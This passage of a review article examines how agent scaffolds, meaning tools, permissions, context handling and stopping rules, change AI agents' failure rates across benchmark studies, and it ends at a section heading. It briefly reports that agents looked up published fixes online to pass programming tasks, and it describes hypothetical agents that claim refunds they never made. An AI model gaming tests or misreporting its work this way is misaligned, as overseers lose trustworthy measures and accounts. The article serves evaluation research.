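# How tools, permissions and scaffolding affect the failure rates of AI agents

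## What a scaffold is and how it could change failure rates

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, with a large language model choosing each step. The model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a customer's account, run a test or send an email on its own. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that does these things. It gives the model text to read and a list of tools, runs the tools the model selects and feeds back the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the scaffold determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. Any of these could make an agent fail more or less often, even if the model stays the same.

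"Harness" is the other common name. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) traces "scaffold" to what engineers assemble before the model runs, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" to the whole layer around the model. In practice the difference does not hold up, because a running agent keeps rebuilding its instructions and tool list. One word, scaffold, can do for both. (An evaluation harness is something else: it runs a finished agent on test tasks and grades the results.)

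*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold and argues that performance is a property of the pair. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise says in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. A failure rate therefore belongs to a model–scaffold pair, meaning one model in one scaffold with fixed settings. A statement that a model fails on 30 percent of tasks is incomplete if it leaves out the scaffold.

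### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for a $40 order, and the customer writes in to ask for a refund. Anthropic outlines a support agent with tools that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of up to $100 and send a confirmation. With another tool to look up past charges, the agent would have what it needs to handle the request. Its loop would then run much like the one *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

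The scaffold begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will read. This includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the customer's message. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from separate modules: a persona, memory from earlier sessions, advice on using each tool, facts about the computing environment, rules of behaviour and specialised skills. A tool description gives the tool's name, an explanation and the format of its arguments. If the description of the refund tool doesn't specify whether amounts are in dollars or cents, the model has to guess, and a wrong guess could turn a refund of 4,000 cents into one of 4,000 dollars. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Define tools*, calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", but this is a vendor's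 advice, and measuring the effect would require an experiment.

The model reads the context and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the identity check, then the list of charges, then the refund. It can request only tools that the developer has listed.

Next the scaffold checks the request against its permissions and executes it if they allow it. A limit of 100 dollars stops the mistaken 4,000-dollar refund regardless of why the model requested it, and a rule that sends large refunds to a human would catch it too. Scaffolds use both written instructions and enforced limits. Codex, for example, adds a message to the context describing which files the agent may change and when it should ask for approval, and it runs commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to Bolin, that sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool.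 Tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that external services use to present their tools, have to enforce their own limits.

A scaffold that executes tool calls also has to handle timeouts. If the payment service does not answer within the time limit, the refund may or may not have gone through. A scaffold that automatically repeats the call could refund the customer twice. One that passes the timeout message to the model lets it check the account before retrying, while one that returns an empty result gives the model very little information about what happened.

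The scaffold then appends the tool's output to the context and calls the model again. Many scaffolds truncate long outputs. If the customer has 300 past charges and the scaffold keeps only the first 100 lines, the duplicate charge may be missing. The model will then conclude that there is nothing to refund, which is correct given what it has read.

Each pass through the loop lengthens the context, but the model's context window (the most text it can process in one call) is fixed. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Codex therefore uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* checks after every tool result whether it needs to do the same. A refund would seldom fill the window, but a long support session could, and if the shortened history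 omits the refund, the agent is more likely to issue it again. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts context management as essential to any agent, along with the loop itself, because the results of earlier steps always have to share the same limited space.

In the basic design, the loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool, such as telling the customer that the money is on its way. Anthropic distinguishes this message from the outcome, which is whether the refund exists in the shop's database. A loop that ends on the message relies on the model's claim that the task is done. Some scaffolds add other stopping rules. According to its documentation, Anthropic's own agent loop lets developers cap the number of turns, which prevents endless loops but can also cut off an agent one step before the refund. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues,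 2026) describes two other mechanisms. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, detects five patterns that show an agent is stuck, such as repeating the same action, and a scaffold called Hermes has a guard that can prevent the model from stopping.

### How far scaffolds differ

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all built for programming, and sorted their parts into seven subsystems. For each subsystem, they recorded the simplest and most elaborate versions they found. Five of the seven relate most directly to how agents fail.

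| Part of the scaffold | Simplest version | Most elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | A plain loop around one tool (Mini-SWE-Agent) | A permanent log of every event, with several tool calls at once (OpenHands) |
| Tools | The command line only (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 43 separately defined tools (Claude Code) |
| Memory and context | The full history, never shortened (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Memory that the agent itself maintains across sessions (Codex) |
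| Safety and permissions | Limits on cost and number of steps (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox (Codex) |
| Sub-agents | None (Aider) | Agents that start further agents (Claude Code) |

The core of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, is roughly 100 lines of code. Its reported pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, was above 74 percent in spring 2026, compared with 77.6 for OpenHands, 72.7 for Claude Code and 69.1 for Codex. Barbaste and colleagues removed these figures from their comparison table because they come from different models and dates and so cannot rank the scaffolds. The figures do cast doubt on the idea that a bigger scaffold is automatically more successful. Most of the extra code in commercial products serves safety, convenience and the ability to add features. A permission system,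 for example, can leave the pass rate unchanged and still be the most important part of the scaffold when something goes wrong.

### Failure rate, error profile and harm

The failure rate is the share of attempted tasks that do not succeed, or one minus the pass rate. It depends heavily on what counts as success. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks and gave partial credit for partly finished work. About 51 percent of runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but only 26 percent earned full credit. The failure rate is therefore about 49 percent if success means scoring at least 0.8, and 74 percent if it means earning full credit. The failure rate is also higher if success requires several successful attempts in a row. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts succeeds three times in a row only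 about 42 percent of the time.

An agent's error profile is how its failures divide among different kinds. Two refund agents might each fail on 10 requests out of 100, one by giving up before it pays and the other by reporting refunds that it never made. A supervisor would need different precautions for each, even though their failure rates are the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize average success rates for not distinguishing an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

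*Harness-Bench* compares two runs in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the same document-collection task in different scaffolds, Hermes and Goose. The agent received the same information about the attachments in both. In Hermes, it left out a valid declaration, recorded it as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It later checked only the files it had selected, so it didn't notice the omission. In Goose, it kept the declaration and sent that participant no reminder. One pair of runs cannot establish that Hermes generally causes omissions, but it illustrates the kind of difference to look for between scaffolds.

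Harm is separate from the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard engineering formula, in which risk is the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity when it does. They score severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A scaffold in which the agent breaks a rule on 4 percent of tasks, always with low severity, has a risk of 0.01. A scaffold with violations on only 2 percent of tasks, all of high severity, has twice the risk, 0.02. An agent can also break a rule while completing its task, for example by refunding the right customer without checking their identity. The scaffold affects severity mainly through the agent's permission scope, meaning the data, systems and actions it can reach without further approval, because this scope determines how much damage a single mistake can do.

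### The precedent in human reliability analysis

Engineers have long had to estimate how working conditions change the error rates of people. Human reliability analysis, which supports risk assessments of nuclear power plants, starts from a baseline probability of error for a type of task. The analyst then adjusts it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure, training, written procedures and the quality of the interface. In SPAR-H, an American method published in 2005, ergonomics is one of eight such factors and has multipliers of its own. With two factors the calculation is

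P = P0 × m1 × m2

where P0 is the baseline probability and m1 and m2 are the multipliers. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, and a larger one makes errors more likely. To take round numbers, a baseline of 0.01 with a multiplier of 10 for a poor interface and 2 for time pressure gives 0.2, or one error in five attempts.

The formula treats the factors as independent, so a poor interface multiplies errors by 10 whether or not the operator is in a hurry. It also uses the same multiplier at every baseline, whether the task is easy or hard. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight specialists, most of them developers of such methods, in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*. Most methods assume independence, but all but one of the developers thought that the factors probably influence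 one another. The usual explanation for multiplying the factors was historical convention. Studies of combined conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly found that the effects add. Under one additive rule, multipliers of 10 and 2 would raise the baseline by a factor of 11 rather than 20.

The formula can also give a result above 1, and some methods need a correction when several bad conditions coincide. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), a framework for simulating teams of operators, also criticizes fixed multipliers for ignoring how conditions interact and change during an event. These problems would also apply to agents, whose context changes at every step.

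For an agent, P0 would be the failure rate on some class of tasks in a reference scaffold, and the multiplier would be the failure-rate ratio, which is the failure rate in another scaffold divided by P0. Ratios and percentage points can give very different impressions, because a five-point gain in the pass rate cuts failures by an eighth if the pass rate starts at 60 percent and by half if it starts at 90 percent. The ratio is also limited when P0 is high. A failure rate of 74 percent can grow by a factor of at most 1.35 before it reaches 100 percent.

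### Three tests for the evidence

Scaffolds can serve as a performance-shaping factor only if the evidence meets three conditions:

1. **Size.** The effect is large enough to matter in a decision about risk.
2. **Consistency.** The effect has a similar size and direction across models and tasks.
3. **Measurability.** The effect stands out from random variation, meaning the differences between reruns of the same model–scaffold pair on the same tasks.

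*Harness-Bench* gives a first idea of how hard it is to meet all three. On size, the gap in average score between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. With GLM-5.3, the share of tasks that earned full credit differed by 13.5 points between OpenCode and Codex. Gaps this large can still correspond to modest ratios between failure rates. For example, if full-credit rates were 20 and 33.5 percent, the failure-rate ratio would be only about 1.2.

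The scaffolds' rankings varied by model. Six of the seven came first for at least one model, so no single scaffold can be recommended to everyone as the best. The seventh, Nanobot, came last for six of the ten models. A single multiplier for Nanobot might therefore be meaningful, while one for Codex would depend on the model used with it.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between reruns. If tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, a full-credit rate near 26 percent on 274 tasks should have a standard deviation between reruns of at most about 2.7 points, and the difference between two such rates should have one of at most just under 4 points. A 5-point gap in full credit could therefore easily be luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the 13.5-point gap, even after allowing for its being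 the widest among the 21 possible pairs of scaffolds for that model.

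## Experiments that keep the model and change the whole scaffold

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to give one model the same tasks in several scaffolds and compare the pass rates. Some researchers who did this found gaps of 10 to almost 50 percentage points. Others also reran each scaffold unchanged as a control, and most of the gaps they found between scaffolds were no larger than a rerun alone could produce.

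### Reports of large effects

The widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the leaderboard lists several models in both SWE-Agent, a scaffold that specialises in repairing software, and HAL Generalist, a general-purpose one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68 percent of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 34 percent in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. The drops for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each amount to 17 of the 50 tasks, far too many to attribute to chance.

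A gap on a leaderboard can come from grading errors as well as luck. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that a grading error caused the gap between two scaffolds in the same leaderboard's results on TAU-bench Airline, where agents change flight reservations for simulated customers.

In a December 2025 newsletter, the research group Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It concluded that the scaffold affected the results more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark. These figures are the largest differences for two models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the typical difference or about current models.

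Two more large figures often appear in this debate. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a spread of 23.8 points between six scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* and 27.4 points between five scaffolds in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a programming benchmark. Both figures come from early versions of the benchmark papers, and the revised versions report smaller spreads. In the current *Harness-Bench*, the average scores of seven scaffolds across all models range from 59.7 to 66.3, and the top five are within one point of one another. The revision changed the scaffolds, models and tasks, so the drop from 23.8 to 6.6 points has no single cause, but it shows how much the spread depends on what researchers choose to include.

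The revised *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) still shows sizeable gaps between scaffolds, and they rest on better data. It tested seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 repair tasks in eight groups of programming languages and averaged three runs of each combination. With the model GLM 5.1, pass rates ranged from 62.9 percent in GenericAgent to 73.1 percent in Hermes. With Qwen 3.6-flash, they ranged from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, with the same scaffolds at the bottom and top. Hermes, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, Nanobot and GenericAgent finished in that order on both models, and a risk model would need this kind of consistency. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest with GLM 5.1, at $86 for the whole benchmark compared with $389 for Hermes, so it may fail more often partly because it does less work.

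### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use results like these to argue that the scaffold is often a stronger influence on performance than the model. They call this the binding constraint thesis. The argument has five steps:

1. A model and a scaffold produce every benchmark score together, but leaderboards usually credit the score to the model.
2. The model sees only the context that the scaffold builds. It remembers nothing from earlier steps unless the scaffold includes it, and it can correct a mistake only if the scaffold returns some evidence of the mistake.
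3. Long tasks depend on three things that the scaffold therefore controls: whether the agent keeps moving towards the goal (stability), how fast relevant information disappears from the context (context drift), and how many steps pass between the detection of a fault and a corrective signal to the model (control lag).
4. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it does not change how the scaffold responds to them.
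5. So when tasks are long and the models are similar in ability, scaffolds account for as much of the variation in scores as models do, or more.

The final claim is that scores often vary at least as much when the scaffold changes and the model stays fixed as when the model changes and the scaffold stays fixed. The claim excludes short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far ahead of the others. An experiment that varied both, on long tasks with comparable models, would count against the claim if changing the model produced more variance than changing the scaffold.

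Steps 2 and 3 establish that a bad scaffold could ruin an agent's performance, since no model can react to error messages that the scaffold hides. But a plain loop that returns every error message already gives the model most of the feedback it needs, so it is less obvious that more machinery would add much. We need experiments to find out whether the scaffolds people actually use differ by much.

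Zhang and colleagues first cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9 to 55.4 percent when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. The researchers then tested three models in three scaffolds they had built, running each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or context compression. The improved one added compression, simpler tool descriptions and retries after tool failures. The full one also checked the agent's work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

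| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

All three models improved with each step up, by 8.5 to 13 points in total. Within any one scaffold, the models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The average scaffold variance was 7.8 times the average model variance.

That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that a leaderboard placed close together, and they deliberately made the three scaffolds different. If one of the models had been weak and all three scaffolds polished, the ratio could easily have been below 1. They do not claim that 7.8 is universal, and they acknowledge that the scaffold variance depends on which scaffolds are tested.

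### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han asked whether changing the scaffold alters the results more than rerunning the same one. They used three finished products: Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, the baseline of roughly 100 lines. They ran seven models in all three on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which should each take a programmer more than an hour. They also ran four of the models on 447 easier tasks, 445 of which could be graded. They repeated the runs for every model in at least one scaffold, and for five of the seven in all three.

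They then counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 percent, while changing the model changed 26 percent. Because tasks switch in both directions, most of these changes cancel out in the overall pass rate.

If a scaffold were better at particular tasks, it should do better on the same ones in a second run. Liu and Han tested this with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of the two scaffolds being compared solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 of those cases and a different one in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun.

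On the larger set, pass rates with Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while Mini-SWE-Agent sends about 800. The additional text made no measurable difference to the average pass rate on these tasks.

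There were two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode:

- With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode passed 70.1 percent of tasks, 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode passed 27 of 45 in both runs, while Mini-SWE-Agent passed 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 23.

The deficit is the more reliable result because it comes from ten times as many tasks. The 14-point lead is a difference of six or seven tasks and the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard set, so it probably overstates the real difference. With the same model on the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. Even so, OpenCode's results are hard to describe with a single multiplier, which would have to be above 1 for one model and below 1 for another.

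Other groups have found similarly small differences. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a University of California, Berkeley study that ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal scaffold called Pi. Each combination attempted 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks three times. Pass rates differed by only a few points between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points between Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands.

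Nearly all of this evidence is about programming, but Liu and Han also tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. For spreadsheet editing, they ruled out any difference above 2 points between scaffolds. For data analysis, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

### An average that hides opposite effects

An average effect close to zero can also mean that a scaffold helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a possible example. It compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many developers. The tasks came from private company software and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The study ran each scaffold twice on each of 80 tasks.

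Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8 percent in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0 percent in deepagents. GPT-5.5 passed 55.6 percent in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4 percent in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the 95 percent interval for the Opus difference runs from −10.0 to 7.5 points, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible.

The Opus average combined two very different results. On 61 tasks from company software, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind. On 19 contest problems, it was 23.7 points ahead. The overall difference is the weighted average of the two:

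(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

In this sample, 24 percent of the tasks were contest problems. If the share had been above about 28 percent, Anthropic's scaffold would have failed less often overall. Which scaffold would fail less often for a company therefore depends on the kind of work it has.

Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems. Randomly shuffling the task labels produced a contrast this strong only 3 times in 1,000, but that figure doesn't account for other ways the tasks could have been divided. GPT-5.5's results don't help confirm the pattern, because it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds. The sample also overrepresents tasks on which Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed in a preliminary round. Arjmandi included all of them, so they made up 30 percent of the sample but only 9 percent of the full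 collection. The result is best treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment.

### Where the large gaps come from

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the scaffold. To run on a benchmark, a scaffold needs an adapter, which is code that passes it the task and collects its answer. Zheng and colleagues ran one scaffold with GLM 5.1 and got a pass rate of 19.3 percent with a bare adapter and 71.2 percent with a complete one. (The early version of the paper gave 19.1 and 73.4 percent.) With the bare adapter, the benchmark could not apply 69 percent of the agent's code changes to the project. About 62 percent of the changes it could apply were correct, so the agent was doing reasonable work, but most of it never reached the grader.

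The 52-point gap from the adapter alone is larger than any gap between scaffolds in this section. The connection to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the standard one. Faults like these would cause failures in a deployed agent, but an engineer can find and repair them, so they are a poor basis for ranking scaffolds.

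**Output limits.** The clearest effect in Liu and Han's study has a similar explanation. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit on the length of a single response, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended with a cut-off response. All but one of those runs failed. Liu and Han then repeated 73 affected tasks twice with a higher limit, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The gain of six or seven tasks per round was not statistically significant, so the limit probably explains only part of OpenCode's deficit.

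**Time limits.** Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Across the whole study, 22 of 81 interrupted runs passed. With Opus 4.8, deepagents ran out of time in 32 of 160 runs, compared with 1 for Anthropic's scaffold, and 11 of the 32 had already produced a correct solution. An early plan for the study was to count all interrupted runs as failures, which would have lowered deepagents' pass rate from 50 to about 43 percent and put Anthropic's scaffold ahead by nearly 6 points instead of behind by about 1. Either rule is defensible, depending on whether the user needs the agent to finish within 20 minutes or can review its files later.

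**Internet access.** In Liu and Han's first runs, the agents could use the web. In 71 percent of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent looked up the published fix for the problem it was supposed to solve. Among graded runs, 96 percent of those that looked up the fix passed, compared with 71 percent of those that never used the network. A scaffold that makes web search convenient could therefore seem better at programming. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked network access.

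In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs in each scaffold. In Goose, the model made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has a tool called "read", but in Goose the model has to read text files through the command line, which other models managed to do. The missing tool affected only 33 tasks, so it can explain at most about a third of the gap. In several other runs, the model worked out the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

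**Specialised and general scaffolds.** Much of the gap between SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist on repair tasks may come from their different purposes. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, has a similar result. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold designed for such analysis scored 13.6 points higher than Claude Code and 23.3 points higher than a minimal scaffold. Both gaps were larger than the one between Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Liu and Han, by contrast, compared three mature products on the programming tasks they were built for.

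The two groups of studies are therefore compatible. Mature scaffolds of the same type tend to produce similar pass rates, and large gaps appear when a scaffold lacks something the task or model needs. This also explains why the minimal scaffold of Zhang, Xu and colleagues trailed by 8.5 to 13 points while the equally simple Mini-SWE-Agent performed about as well as Claude Code. Their scaffold had wordy tool descriptions and stopped after 50 steps. Mini-SWE-Agent gives the model one well-tested tool and could take up to 300 steps in Liu and Han's experiment.

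### What small samples can detect

Even a large gap may be mostly chance if the benchmark is small. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o had an average reward of 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another. There were only 15 tasks, so these averages mean that the model passed 10 tasks in the first scaffold and 6 in the second. It passed six tasks in the first scaffold but not the second, and two in the second but not the first. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 29 percent of the time.

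The team also reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold with nothing changed, and it passed 13 tasks instead of 11. That two-task change is half the largest difference between scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold came last for all three models, which is some evidence that it is worse, but the results are too noisy to estimate reliably how much worse.

Liu and Han calculated what their own samples could detect. When two scaffolds attempt the same tasks, only those with different outcomes help to tell them apart. If 13 percent of outcomes differ, 45 tasks yield about six. Suppose that all six favour the same scaffold. The probability of this by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, just below the usual threshold of 5 percent. With five tasks it is 6 percent, which is above the threshold. So a comparison on 45 tasks has almost no room for error:

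| Number of tasks | What one run of each scaffold can detect |
|---|---|
| 45 | A difference of 13 points about half the time; no difference, however large, four times in five |
| 445 | A difference of about 5 points four times in five |

These figures assume the rate of disagreement that Liu and Han observed. A gap as large as the one on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would produce far more disagreement. For ordinary gaps, though, the table shows that much of the published evidence is too weak to rely on. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertised a 2.4-point advantage over Claude Code, an advantage too small for a single run on 445 tasks to detect reliably.

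Experiments on large benchmarks still need reruns. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. On the rerun, Mini-SWE-Agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The second run alone would have looked like evidence that the scaffold affects performance.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment behind the binding constraint thesis, where two runs on 100 tasks leave considerable random variation. If reruns changed 13 percent of outcomes there too, three equally capable models would have an expected variance of about 2.2, close to the measured model variance of 2.4. The models also swapped order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, where chance alone would give four or five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about differences between models, and the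 model variance, which is the denominator of the 7.8 ratio, may be almost entirely noise. The gains from the minimal to the full scaffold are more credible, because they are larger and appear in all three models.

For a company with one recurring task, the problem can be worse. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They ran six model–scaffold pairs 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairs. When two pairs were compared using three runs of each, the weaker pair scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that telling the scaffolds apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

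### The gaps as failure-rate ratios

A risk model would need these results as failure-rate ratios. The table converts some of the larger gaps, so its ratios are higher than those for a typical pair of scaffolds.

| Study and model | Failure rate, better scaffold | Failure rate, worse scaffold | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 66% | 34 | 2.1 |
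| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5 | 54% | 88% | 34 | 1.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-flash | 37.2% | 61.5% | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 | 26.9% | 37.1% | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | 34.5% | 47.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Arjmandi, Claude Opus 4.8, company software | 53.3% | 62.3% | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Arjmandi, Claude Opus 4.8, contest problems | 15.8% | 39.5% | 23.7 | 2.5 |
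| Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B | 20.7% | 29.9% | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.9% | 6.9% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Even a 34-point drop in the success rate only about doubles the failure rate. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 4.9 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 6.9 percent in Mini-SWE-Agent. That gap is only 2 points, but it raises the failure rate by about 40 percent, roughly the same proportion as OpenCode's 9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han's finding that most scaffolds are within 5 points of one another is therefore less reassuring for strong models, because 5 points could double their failure rate.

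The 2-point gap for Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons. Finding out whether the gap is real would take many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the full 500 tasks.

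## How much of the variation in outcomes scaffolds explain

The gaps in the previous section each come from comparing a few chosen scaffolds. Variance decomposition estimates how much each factor contributes to the differences in outcomes across all the models and scaffolds in an experiment. In a recent programming experiment, scaffolds accounted for only 0.29 percent of the variation, yet one model failed almost twice as often in one scaffold as in another. Both figures can be true, but only the second is in a form that could be used in a risk model.

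### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, X and Y, and two such experiments give these pass rates:

| Model | First experiment, X | First experiment, Y | Second experiment, X | Second experiment, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun deviation

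In the first experiment, the overall average is 65. Model A averages 75, so its effect is +10, and B's is −10. Scaffold X averages 70, so its effect is +5, and Y's is −5. Adding these effects to the overall average gives every score exactly (A in X is 65 + 10 + 5 = 80), so there is no interaction between model and scaffold.

In the second experiment, the model effects are the same, but both scaffolds average 65, so they have no effect of their own. The averages predict a score of 75 for A in X, but A scores 80, and this 5-point difference is the interaction.

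Shares of variance come from squaring the effects and adding them up over all the scores. In both experiments, the models account for 80 percent of the variance. The other 20 percent comes from the scaffold in the first experiment and from the interaction between model and scaffold in the second. An analyst could apply a single penalty to scaffold Y in the first experiment. In the second, model A performs worse with Y and model B performs better, so any single penalty is wrong for one of them.

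If the data are single attempts instead of averages, the task is another factor, because some tasks are harder than others for every agent. The remainder is the variation that the named factors don't explain.

### A scaffold share of 0.29 percent

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The benchmark is a cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro, with 480 of the original 731 tasks repaired or removed, mostly because of faults in the instructions, tests or grading. One scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and let commands run longer.

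| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7 percent of the variance in whether an attempt passed, the model for 2.65 percent, the scaffold for 0.29 percent and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36 percent. The remaining 65.0 percent is hard to interpret because each model–scaffold pair attempted each task only once, so random variation between runs can't be separated from any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular tasks.

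Dan and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly affects how many tokens an agent uses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-Agent. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds showed a statistically significant difference, a 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3. Inkling was the exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

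### From a share of variance to a failure-rate ratio

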